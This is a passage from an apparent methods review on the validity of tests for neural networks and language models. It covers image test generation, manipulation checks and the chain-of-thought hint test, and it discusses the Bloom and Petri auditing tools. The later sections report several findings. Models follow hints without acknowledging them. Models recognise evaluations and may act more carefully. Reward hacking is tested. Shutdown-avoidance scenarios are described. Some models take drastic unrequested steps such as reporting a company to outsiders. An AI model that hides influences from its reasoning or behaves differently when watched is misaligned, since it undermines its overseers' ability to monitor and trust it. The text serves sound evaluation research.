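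1. People label a small share of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. The program trains a simple classifier on the 13 measures for these pairs.
3. It accepts its own predictions for the other pairs wherever its confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.8.
4. A person labels a random batch of the pairs that remain, and the program retrains. It repeats this until no pairs are left.

One test of HiL-TV used 847 photographs of power-line equipment in South Korea. A company had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to the photographs so that it could test its fault detector for use in Canadian weather. An altered image was valid only if it looked right and showed the same defects as the original, so a cracked insulator had to stay cracked. HiL-TV reached 96 per cent accuracy when people labelled 19.5 per cent of the pairs of original and altered images, and 99 per cent when they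 labelled 43 per cent. On a public set of 1,574 small photographs, people had to label 48.8 and 82.1 per cent of the pairs to reach the same accuracies.

These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled. If people labelled the same 19.5 per cent and the tester accepted everything else, accuracy on the power-line images would be about 63 per cent. On the public set, labelling 48.8 per cent and accepting the rest would give about 90 per cent, so HiL-TV added much less to accuracy there.

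The savings may be smaller in practice. Ghobari and colleagues simulated the human answers from existing labels, so the simulated person never made a mistake. They had also removed about 13 per cent of the power-line images because two labellers disagreed on them, and these were probably among the hardest. The quoted results are the best of 720 configurations per dataset, so they may partly reflect luck, and the researchers could identify the best configurations only because they knew all the correct labels.

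The best measure also varied between datasets. The similarity of features from another network correlated with validity at 0.78 on the power-line images but 0.01 on the public ones. Reconstruction error, which SelfOracle relies on, correlated at only 0.02 on the power-line images. Ghobari and colleagues think their autoencoder's design didn't suit those images.

### Measurements on images from diffusion models

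Diffusion models produce more convincing images than older generators, but the images can still be invalid as tests. Of the 6,493 power-line images that remained after labelling, only 54.2 per cent were valid.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic search with an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. Two people judged each image that changed the classifier's answer. The table shows how many of these apparent failures were in the domain and had kept their label, for the larger of two step sizes. An image counts as unusable if the judges disagreed about whether it was in the domain, so the figures are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's.

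| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small colour photographs | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures for all three kinds of photograph but the fewest for digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, plain images give the model too little detail to work with.

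A newer diffusion method did better with photographs. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports that people judged 78.7 per cent of its images to have kept their original label, compared with 46.3 per cent for an earlier diffusion generator and 28.7 per cent for Mimicry, which uses a GAN. The new method penalises pixel changes, which may help preserve labels. The study was small, with 20 raters and 20 images from the new method. Agreement between the raters was only fair, and the earlier diffusion generator covered only two of the ten classes.

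*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a far higher rate, with people judging that 299 of 300 images from its diffusion model had kept their label. But these 300 were a random sample of all its altered images, while Maryam and colleagues examined only images that had changed the classifier's answer. If 10 of 1,000 altered images have lost their label and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, it makes about 50 real mistakes on the other 990. The 10 images that lost their label add about 10 false mistakes, so a sixth of the apparent failures are false. If the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes only about 10 real mistakes, and half of the apparent failures are false.

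The better the network, the more carefully testers have to check its apparent failures. Riccio and Tonella found that the failures their generator produced for a good network were more often invalid than those it produced for a poor one.

### When an input outside the domain is worth keeping

Inputs outside the domain distort estimates of how reliable a network will be in use. Ghobari and colleagues point out that these inputs create errors that would never occur in practice, and that they use up testing time, so real flaws can go unnoticed. Developers then have to sort through the false alarms and, Dola and colleagues warn, may give up on automatic test generation.

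Some inputs from outside the domain do occur in use, however. People will show an animal classifier pictures of cars, and a tester may want to know whether the system refuses them. Dola and colleagues propose placing a detector before the network to reject such inputs. Testers would then need images from outside the domain for the detector, while testing the network would require only images within it.

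Strange images are more worth keeping when the aim is to compare what two networks have learned. Many of Golan and colleagues' controversial images looked meaningless to people, so keeping only recognisable digits would have removed much of their evidence of how the networks differ.

Networks can also disagree on such images by chance. Training does little to directly constrain a network's answers to images unlike any it has seen, so two copies of one network trained from different random starting weights might disagree too. Running the same search on such a pair would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. A network's performance on strange images also doesn't show how often it will fail on ordinary ones. For reading postcodes, Golan and colleagues' plain Capsule Network would be a better choice than their Analysis by Synthesis model, even though the Capsule Network did worse on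 controversial images.

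## Checking that a test condition had its intended effect

An input can reach its target, belong to the right domain and keep its label, but still not have the effect the experimenter intended. For example, an experimenter might add a deadline to an email to test the earlier question of whether an email assistant answers urgent messages more briefly. If the assistant doesn't treat the deadline as a sign of urgency, the experimenter can't use the length of its reply to answer that question.

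A psychologist who plays sad music to study how sadness affects memory can't assume that the music made anyone sad, so they also ask the participants how they feel. This is called a manipulation check. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends such checks for experiments on language models, along with controls for the wording, position and format of the prompt.

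### The steps for a language model

The experimenter first states the intended change, here that the assistant treats the email as more urgent, and then measures it separately from the main outcome, the length of the reply. The experimenter can start a new conversation and ask the assistant to rate each email's urgency from 1 to 10. Asking in the same conversation could change the reply.

The ratings of the edited email need to be compared with those of the unedited email and those of an email with an irrelevant edit of the same length. If the real edit is "I need this by noon today", the irrelevant one could be "I wrote this at noon today". Suppose the average rating is 3.0 for the unedited email, 3.4 with the irrelevant sentence and 7.1 with the deadline. The deadline raised the rating by 4.1 points, but 0.4 of that could come from adding any sentence of this kind. *From Prompts to Constructs*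 (Lin, 2027) lists prompt length among the differences that can be mistaken for the effect of a condition.

Finally, the experimenter repeats the check with other wordings. Suppose five ways of stating the same deadline raise the rating by 30, 28, 4, 2 and 1 per cent. The average is 13 per cent, but two sentences account for nearly all of it, so the deadline itself is probably not the cause. Testing only the first sentence, even a thousand times, would not have revealed this. Lin cites a case in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

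### The hint test

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers want to know whether this text includes what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the usual test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models followed suggestions added to their prompts without mentioning them. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the experimenter checks whether it credits the hint in its reasoning.

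The manipulation check is whether the model switches its answer after seeing the hint, and the main outcome is whether it mentions the hint. If the hint had no effect on the answer, failing to mention it shouldn't count against the model.

Suppose a model picks the hinted answer for 8 per cent of questions without the hint and 38 per cent with it, so the hint's effect is 30 percentage points. Of every 38 hinted answers the model gives with the hint, it would have given at most 8 anyway, so the hint is responsible for at least 30, or about 79 per cent. The share is higher if the hint sometimes deters the model from choosing the hinted answer. If it does so in 3 of the 8 cases, the model would have given only 5 of the 38 answers anyway, and the hint is responsible for the other 33, or about 87 per cent.

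Experimenters usually look at individual switches instead of these totals, and some switches happen by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed their answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time through randomness or sensitivity to the prompt, so they studied hints that caused more switches, typically 10 to 30 per cent in the reasoning models. A second model then judged whether the reasoning described the hint's influence, which required more than repeating the hint's words. For the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the hint's influence in 59 per cent of switches, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the training in reasoning. When the user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model's reasoning acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

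Chen and colleagues, in a well-known study from 2025, corrected their score for chance switches. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the formula as

score = min{ m / α, 1 }

where m is the share of switches in which the explanation mentions the hint, and α is a factor between 0 and 1 that allows for chance. Suppose 20 answers switch to the hinted option, 3 of them by chance, and the explanation mentions the hint in 10. Then m is 0.50. If α is the share of switches that the hint caused, it is 17/20, or 0.85, and the score rises to 0.59. The correction is fair to the model, which had no hint to confess in the three chance cases.

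### What the hint test has found

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for tell-tale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table covers the five kinds of hint that added text.

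| Hint | Switches in 5,976 runs | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

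The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A. The answer switched in only 186 runs, or 3.1 per cent, which is within the range Chua and Evans found without any hint. This hint may therefore have had no effect, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints.

Young's rule makes no allowance for chance, which matters most for the hints that caused few switches. If 2 per cent of runs, about 120, would have switched to the hinted answer anyway, the rate of acknowledgement rises from 35.5 to about 44 per cent for the first hint in the table, but only from 79.4 to about 82 per cent for the last. Chance would therefore explain a small part of the gap between them. The choice of judge has a larger effect. For the hint giving a professor's opinion, one judging method puts the rate at 54 per cent and the other at 97, because mentioning a professor is easier than showing that the professor's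 view decided the answer.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may all have contributed to the difference. A percentage for how honestly a model explains itself therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge were used.

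*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports results for a more recent set of 11 models. For each model, it takes the share of all questions on which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracts the share on which the model chose that answer with no hint. A model that silently follows the hint on 20 per cent of questions and picks the same answer on 8 per cent without it would score 0.12. For simple hints, the scores ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Each model answered only 60 questions, so 0.03 amounts to about two questions and could easily be chance.

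Dhoot and colleagues also used complex hints, which reveal an answer only after a calculation. They took from Emmons and colleagues the idea that a model can't follow such a hint silently if it has to write out the calculation. Silent following fell close to zero for most models. However, a model may fail to follow a complex hint because it can't do the calculation or because it could but doesn't, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish the two.

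Each model was asked to decode the hints with and without written reasoning, to check whether the hints were hard in the intended sense. The measure was the accuracy with written reasoning minus the accuracy without it. A large difference means the model needs to write out its working. Most models needed to do this to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did, with a difference of at most 0.12. Most models solved logic puzzles without written reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b needed it. The same "complex" hint therefore created different test conditions for different models. Anyone using this measure also has to look at the two accuracies themselves, because a difference near zero could mean that the model fails either way.

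### An instruction that worked in one model and not in another

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports a check that passed in a pilot but failed in the main experiment. Ten copies of a language model played people in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. In one condition, all ten received an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse harmful demands and protect the vulnerable. The control omitted this instruction. A program used keyword lists to count protective language in both conditions, and the check required the ratio of the two amounts to be above 1.2.

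| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (earlier studies) | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 |

The instruction raised protective language in Llama but lowered it by about a quarter in GPT-4o-mini when the simulation was in Japanese. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen had both passed the check in the pilot, which had only three runs per condition. Fukui had used this Qwen model to replace another that failed the pilot. Some of a model's success in a short pilot may be luck, so choosing a model because it passed has the same risk as choosing the prompt with the most hits in ten runs.

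Fukui kept all the runs and treated the failure as a finding about how models differ. The main outcome was an index of group breakdown, which adds the shares of utterances with private monologue and sexual content and subtracts the share with protective language. In English, the index fell by 1.21 standard deviations for GPT-4o-mini, even though its protective language did not increase. Fukui takes this as a sign that the instruction changed behaviour in another way, but concedes that it may not have influenced these two models.

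The check also overlaps with the outcome, because protective language is part of the index. An instruction that only made the agents use more protective words would both pass the check and improve the index. A separate measure, such as whether an agent refused a particular demand, would avoid this.

In another experiment, Fukui told the agents to address individuals by name instead of the group, hoping to make their protection less vague. In Japanese, the number of references to the group for every reference to an individual fell from 310 to 43, so the check passed. In English, it rose from 39 to 71. The index still did not improve in Japanese. It rose by a third of a standard deviation, though the confidence interval included no change. Some agents had inserted a name into the same kind of group message, as in "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together". The check measured whether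 the agents used names, which was easier to change than whom they were trying to help.

Keyword counts can also be badly wrong. GPT-4o-mini often used the Japanese word "minasan", meaning "everyone". The counting program treated its ending, "-san", as a sign of an individual's name and reported 1.4 group references for each individual one. After Fukui corrected this, the ratio was 1,555 to 1.

### Passages that a model learned and then lost

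A test condition can also be a piece of training data. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested what difference a single example makes to a finished model. They trained 32 small language models from scratch, in eight sets of four. Each set had a different random start, but the models within a set had the same starting weights and the same data, except for one of the 256 rows of text used at step 200 of 9,536. One model kept the original row. For the other three, they replaced it with a row containing a 194-token passage, which was fluent prose about a real musician for one model, fluent prose about an invented musician for another, and random characters for the third.

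This design allows unusually good controls. The models in each set were bit-for-bit identical until step 200, so they could not have differed by chance before then. The two fluent passages were the same length and changed the gradient for the whole batch by almost the same amount, differing by 0.14 per cent. The random characters, an irrelevant edit of the same length, changed it by about 10 per cent more.

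To check whether the passages had any effect, Speck and Shepard compared the loss at step 200 with the twin's. Only the random characters made a detectable difference (p = 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.5 per cent of the time). The p-values for the fluent passages were 0.50 and 0.86. The result for the random characters is still uncertain because it was one of four exploratory comparisons, and the simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by four, raises it to 0.06.

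The fourth comparison, between the two fluent passages, was nearly meaningless despite its p-value of about 2 in a million. The models given the two passages had identical weights, so the difference showed only that two fixed texts are not equally easy to predict, and changing a comma could also have produced such a difference.

The check was also a poor way to detect learning, because it measured the loss before the model had learned from the new row, and the passage made up only 0.074 per cent of the tokens in the batch. Speck and Shepard got a different result fifty steps later, when they tested directly how well the models predicted the passage itself. In all eight sets, and for both fluent passages, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better than those that had seen the other one. The cross-entropy was lower by 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for the other. By the end of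 training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference.

The main outcomes came from comparing the finished models, after this decay, and also showed no detectable effect. Without the check at fifty steps, one might conclude that the models never learned the passage. A check should therefore measure the intended change directly, and at least once close to the time of the main outcome.

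Another problem is that the fluent passages differ in truth as well as familiarity. The passage about the real musician is true, and that musician's name appears four times in the training data, whereas the invented musician's name never appears. Any difference between the passages could come from either factor, and matching the gradients doesn't help to decide which.

### Representing a condition without acting on it

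A model may register a condition without using it in its decisions. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the realisation effect. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, but less after a realised loss, once they have sold the shares.

Walsh and Barkett described gains and losses of both kinds to several language models, then asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The descriptions changed the models' answers, but not in the way they change people's. For example, larger realised losses led to higher wagers than smaller ones. Checking only whether the condition changed the output would have missed this difference.

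The researchers then averaged the activations of one model, Gemma 3 4B, over 756 descriptions of realised outcomes and over 756 matching descriptions of paper outcomes. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction in the model's activations. New descriptions of realised outcomes lay further along this direction, on average, than descriptions of paper outcomes, even when a different language model had written them. So Gemma's activations differed between the two conditions.

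But a prompt's position along the direction did not predict Gemma's wagers once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompts. The controls reduced the increase in wagers from 84 francs per standard deviation to 5 francs, which was not significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in position and the change in wager was 0.07.

The strongest test was steering, which means changing the activations directly. If Gemma used this direction to decide on risk, pushing its activations towards "realised" and towards "paper" should have moved the wagers in opposite ways. Instead, the average wager rose slightly in both cases, by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero.

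Walsh and Barkett conclude that a readable representation need not control behaviour. That is right as a general warning, but their own positive control weakens the evidence that it applies to Gemma. They asked the model to label each outcome as "realised" or "paper", and steering barely changed its answers. The share labelled "realised" rose from 14 to 20 per cent with a push towards "realised" and fell to 12 per cent with a push towards "paper". If steering hardly affected how the model classified the outcome, it would hardly affect the wager either, even in a model whose wagers depended on the difference. The control also had faults, such as instructions that appeared twice in some prompts, and it used a slightly different steering direction. The experiment shows that this way of steering didn't shift risk choices, but it leaves open whether Gemma ignores realisation when it makes them.

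### Whether the model responded to the meaning or the words

A manipulation can pass a check in every wording and still lack construct validity. Psychologists call an idea such as anxiety or social pressure a construct, and a manipulation has construct validity if it really changes the construct in question. Lin gives the example of the prompt "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?", which may well make a model agree more often. Social pressure works in people through the wish to belong or to keep their status, but the prompt may simply make words of agreement more likely because such words often follow it in the training data.

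The hint test is similarly ambiguous. A professor's opinion is some evidence that an answer is correct. A model that switches to the professor's answer may be weighing the evidence sensibly, deferring to authority, or copying a letter it has just read.

A manipulation can also change more than the experimenter intended. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model decided whether to buy a product at various prices. When the price rose, the model seemed to assume that competitors' and past prices were higher too, and at first it became more likely to buy. Stating competitors' prices in the prompt caused a new distortion by drawing attention to them. Telling the model which variable the experiment was changing restored a plausible pattern, but a model that knows this may no longer decide as a shopper would.

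One reply to the objection is a factorial design, which varies the intended cause and a suspected rival separately and tests every combination. Lin criticises a study that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English, so that nobody could separate the effect of identity from that of language. Suppose the full design had given these rates of agreement with some statement:

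| | Prompt in Chinese | Prompt in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese identity | 60% | 42% |
| American identity | 55% | 38% |

In the original design, the results are 60 and 38 per cent, an apparent cultural difference of 22 points. In the full design, changing the identity makes a difference of 5 points when the prompt is in Chinese and 4 when it is in English, an average of 4.5. Changing the language makes a difference of 18 points for one identity and 17 for the other, an average of 17.5. Most of the apparent cultural difference therefore came from the language of the prompt.

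A factorial design tests only the alternative explanations that the experimenter thought to include. Crossing "Everyone agrees" with different fonts and answer labels would rule out formatting, but not learned associations between words. To test for those, the experimenter needs a factor that should affect the model's answer under one explanation but not the other. In the hint test, the experimenter could attribute the hinted answer to either a professor or the roll of a die. A model that weighs evidence should ignore the die, whereas one that copies the letter should give the hinted answer in both cases.

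The other approach is to measure inside the network. Lin recommends interventions such as disabling a component, or copying activations from one run into another, to test whether the supposed mechanism produces the behaviour. Interventions provide stronger evidence than reading a condition from the activations, as the experiment with Gemma illustrates. But they require access to the model's weights, and researchers still have to argue that the component corresponds to the construct.

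How much checking an experimenter needs to do depends on the claim. Showing that a sentence makes the model agree more often requires controls for wording and chance, but no theory of conformity. Showing that the model gives in to social pressure requires much more. The requirements in Lin's workflow increase in the same way, from using a model as a tool to treating it as a model of the human mind. The weaker claim is enough for many safety tests, because a harmful response is a problem whatever caused it.

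### Why dropping failed runs can bias the comparison

Dropping the runs that fail the check and analysing only the rest can make an effect appear where none exists, because the runs that pass may also differ in other ways from those that fail.

Suppose an experimenter has 50 short emails and 50 long ones, and the assistant gives a brief reply to 60 per cent of the short emails and 20 per cent of the long ones, whether or not they are urgent. With the unedited emails, it gives 30 + 10 = 40 brief replies in 100 runs. The experimenter then adds a deadline to every email. The assistant rates 45 of the short emails as urgent but only 15 of the long ones, because the deadline is easier to miss in a long email. The experimenter keeps only these 60 runs, which contain 27 + 3 = 30 brief replies, or 50 per cent. Urgency has no effect on the replies, but it seems to raise the rate of brief ones by 10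 percentage points because dropping the failed runs left mostly short emails.

Applying a check to the unedited emails as well can increase the false effect. Suppose the assistant rates 10 of the short unedited emails as urgent, and the experimenter drops them. The other 90 runs have 24 + 10 = 34 brief replies, or 38 per cent, and the false effect grows to 12 percentage points.

Walsh and Barkett had a version of this problem because steering sometimes made Gemma return something other than the two whole numbers they had asked for. At one setting, this happened for 106 of 216 prompts written by one language model, but only 46 of 216 written by another. An analysis of only the well-formed replies would therefore include more prompts from the second model. Walsh and Barkett compared each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt, so both sides had the same mix of prompts. The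 same approach would work for the emails, because the unedited versions of the 60 emails that passed also got 30 brief replies, and the false effect disappears. However, the result then applies only to emails in which the assistant detects a deadline. The check should also come from a separate run, since a random quirk in one run could affect both the urgency rating and the reply.

The hint test has this kind of selection built in, because it scores explanations only when the model has switched its answer. Models switch on different questions, so their acknowledgement rates may not be comparable. Luo and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to ignore any opinion the user expressed, and its score fell from 0.225 to 0.019. The instruction may have made the explanations less honest. It may also have stopped the model from following the hints it would have acknowledged, so that most of the remaining switches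 were accidental or ones it didn't acknowledge. Dhoot and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by all the questions instead of only those where the model followed the hint.

Selecting on something measured before the condition begins is safer. Dhoot and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. The hint can't have affected which questions were kept, so the selection doesn't bias the comparison between hinted and unhinted runs. But the result describes only the questions that passed the filter. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the filter roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints and made almost no difference for simple ones.

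It is usually best to run the check in a pilot, improve the edit until it works, and then keep every run of the main experiment. If the edit still works only some of the time, the experimenter can divide the overall effect by the share of cases in which it worked, instead of dropping runs. Suppose the assistant rates 60 per cent of edited emails and 10 per cent of unedited ones as urgent, and the edit raises the share of brief replies by 10 percentage points overall. The edit changed the rating in 50 per cent of cases, so its effect in those cases is 10/0.5, or 20 points. This calculation assumes that the edit never makes an email seem less urgent and that it affects replies only by making the email seem urgent. The second assumption would be false if the assistant also shortened its replies whenever an email mentioned a time of day.

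## Scenarios written by language models, and whether the tested model takes them for real

A person can write a sentence stating a deadline, a control sentence and a few rewordings in minutes. Testing how a model behaves as an agent requires a more elaborate scenario, which might include instructions from an employer, consistent files and a user who gives sensible answers for 30 turns. Researchers increasingly have one language model write such scenarios and act them out with the model under test, called the target. Another model, the judge, then scores the conversation.

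### Bloom's four stages

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a program from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that measures how often a chosen behaviour appears. The researcher describes the behaviour in a configuration file, the seed, which also specifies the models to use and can include example conversations. Suppose that the behaviour is overpraising poor work. Bloom then goes through four stages:

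1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any examples, and writes an account of how the behaviour might appear and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. In one, a user might ask for comments on a business plan with an obvious arithmetic error. Each scenario describes the situation, the user, the target's standing instructions (its system prompt) and any tools it can use.
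3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation ends when the behaviour has appeared or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and can also score qualities such as realism. A further model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7. Suppose one model's five runs score 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10, and another's all score 6. Both average 6, but the elicitation rate is 60 per cent for the first model and zero for the second. The rate counts severe cases and ignores mild ones, however frequent, so Bloom can also report the average score.

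Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour. Even with the same seed, Bloom writes new scenarios each time, and the conversations depend on the target's replies. The overall rates were usually stable across repeats, but individual scenarios were less stable. Scenarios with middling average scores sometimes produced the behaviour and sometimes didn't when repeated, while those that nearly always or almost never produced it changed little.

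The choice of models for the early stages also affects the result. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed only the model that played the user. The target had instructions to become more and more peppy during a conversation. With most models in the user's role, the target scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary model, but with GPT-5 it scored only about 1 point higher. An elicitation rate therefore depends on the seed and the set of models as well as the target, and Gupta and colleagues ask people to cite the seed with every result. Rankings seem more robust than rates. In a test of whether models favour themselves when making decisions, Anthropic found that changing the number of examples, the length of the conversations or the amount of reasoning altered the rates but largely preserved the order of the models.

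### Checking Bloom against known tendencies and human labels

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model shows most of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues used positive controls. They gave Claude models ten sets of instructions, each producing a different odd tendency, such as flattery, and hid the instructions from the models that ran and judged the conversations. With 50 runs per version, Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten tendencies.

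The exception was self-promotion, for which Anthropic's chart shows an elicitation rate of about 65 per cent for the ordinary model and 57 per cent for the altered one when Bloom had examples to work from. Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. As with other positive controls, the nine successes don't show that Bloom would find weaker or rarer tendencies.

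To test the judge, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. In Anthropic's chart, GPT-5 had 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B had 0.23. Part of the gap may come from the judge's instructions, which Gupta and colleagues had refined by studying the mistakes of the two leading Claude models. Opus agreed best with the human scores at the top and bottom of the scale, which helps when the result depends on a threshold.

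### Petri's auditor adapts as it goes

Bloom measures a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen. Anthropic built a companion program, Petri, to explore what a model might do. The researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to investigate. A model called the auditor makes a plan, writes the target's system prompt, invents tools and sends the first message. After each reply, it chooses its next step, such as pressing a point, inventing a new file, or rolling the conversation back to try a different approach. The judge then scores the conversation on many qualities, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise).

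Petri can roll back a conversation and try different messages, so it searches over whole messages as the token-swapping programs search over tokens. The share of audits in which a behaviour appears therefore also depends on how extensively the auditor searched. Bloom has no rollback and runs each scenario forwards.

In the first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some scenarios placed the model in a fictional company with evidence of wrongdoing hidden in its files, and some models reported the company to outsiders. Anthropic then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction that gave the model freedom to act reduced reporting the most. Some models tried to report the company even when its supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying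 to prevent harm.

### Measuring whether a test looks like a test

All these results matter only if the target behaves in the scenario as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how it behaves. A model that acts more carefully when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can lead a model to recognise a test. Some come from the environment, such as a user who writes implausibly or a tool that returns contradictory results, and better simulation can remove them. Others come from the task itself. For example, a scenario about whether a model will resist being shut down has to include a threatened shutdown, which is rare in real conversations.

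The simplest measure is to count the conversations in which the tested model says that it may be in a test, usually in its written reasoning. This misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did better on this count than its predecessor, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

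Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead show a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this, pairing the same audit with many real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If an audit beats 8 of 25 real transcripts, its win rate is 32 per cent. A judge that could only guess would produce a win rate of 50 per cent on average.

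Kissane and colleagues also had the judge rate single transcripts from 0 to 10. The ratings bunched at a few values, and the judge sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests. Win rates varied more smoothly, so small improvements were easier to notice. But a win rate of 50 per cent isn't always the right standard. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, those with harmful requests consistently lost to ordinary ones, so a perfect imitation of a harmful request would lose too.

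*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the count of remarks as a lower limit on evaluation awareness and the win rate as probably closer to an upper limit. The judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test and can compare it with a real one, while the target has neither advantage during an audit.

### The changes in Petri 2.0

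Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, has two changes meant to make audits more realistic. A realism classifier, a language model instructed to look for implausible behaviour, checks each of the auditor's actions and can require a rewrite before the target sees it. The developers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied nobody was watching, and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and appear later.

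Anthropic tested these changes on ten target models with two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the median relative fall in evaluation awareness was 21.7 per cent with the new seeds, 37.2 per cent with the classifier and 47.3 per cent with both, which would reduce a rate of 20 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. If the two methods worked independently, the combined fall would be about 51 per cent (1 − 0.783 × 0.628), so their effects seem to overlap only a little. However, the developers had revised the seeds by watching for remarks about being tested, and had no firm evidence of how much unspoken recognition had fallen.

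Misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, especially when Anthropic applied both changes. A likely reason, which Anthropic found by reading these conversations, is that some models missed the better-hidden opportunity. Suppose 40 of 100 targets find a planted file and 10 misuse it, and after the rewrite 20 find it and 5 misuse it. The overall rate of misuse has halved, but it is still one in four among the targets that found the file. A manipulation check for such a test therefore has to record whether the target found the opportunity.

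### Taking material from real use

An auditor that invents a whole software project tends to make it too tidy, so Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. They tested this approach on reward hacking, getting a good score without doing the task properly. In five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass and the user asked it not to change the tests. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

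Over 50 audits in each condition, the average win rate was 4.6 per cent for standard Petri and 32.8 per cent with the real material. Counts of remarks and single ratings also improved. The judge flagged audits as too clean much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to track. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

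Real material helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In a test where the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent this, adding only the library left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3 per cent.

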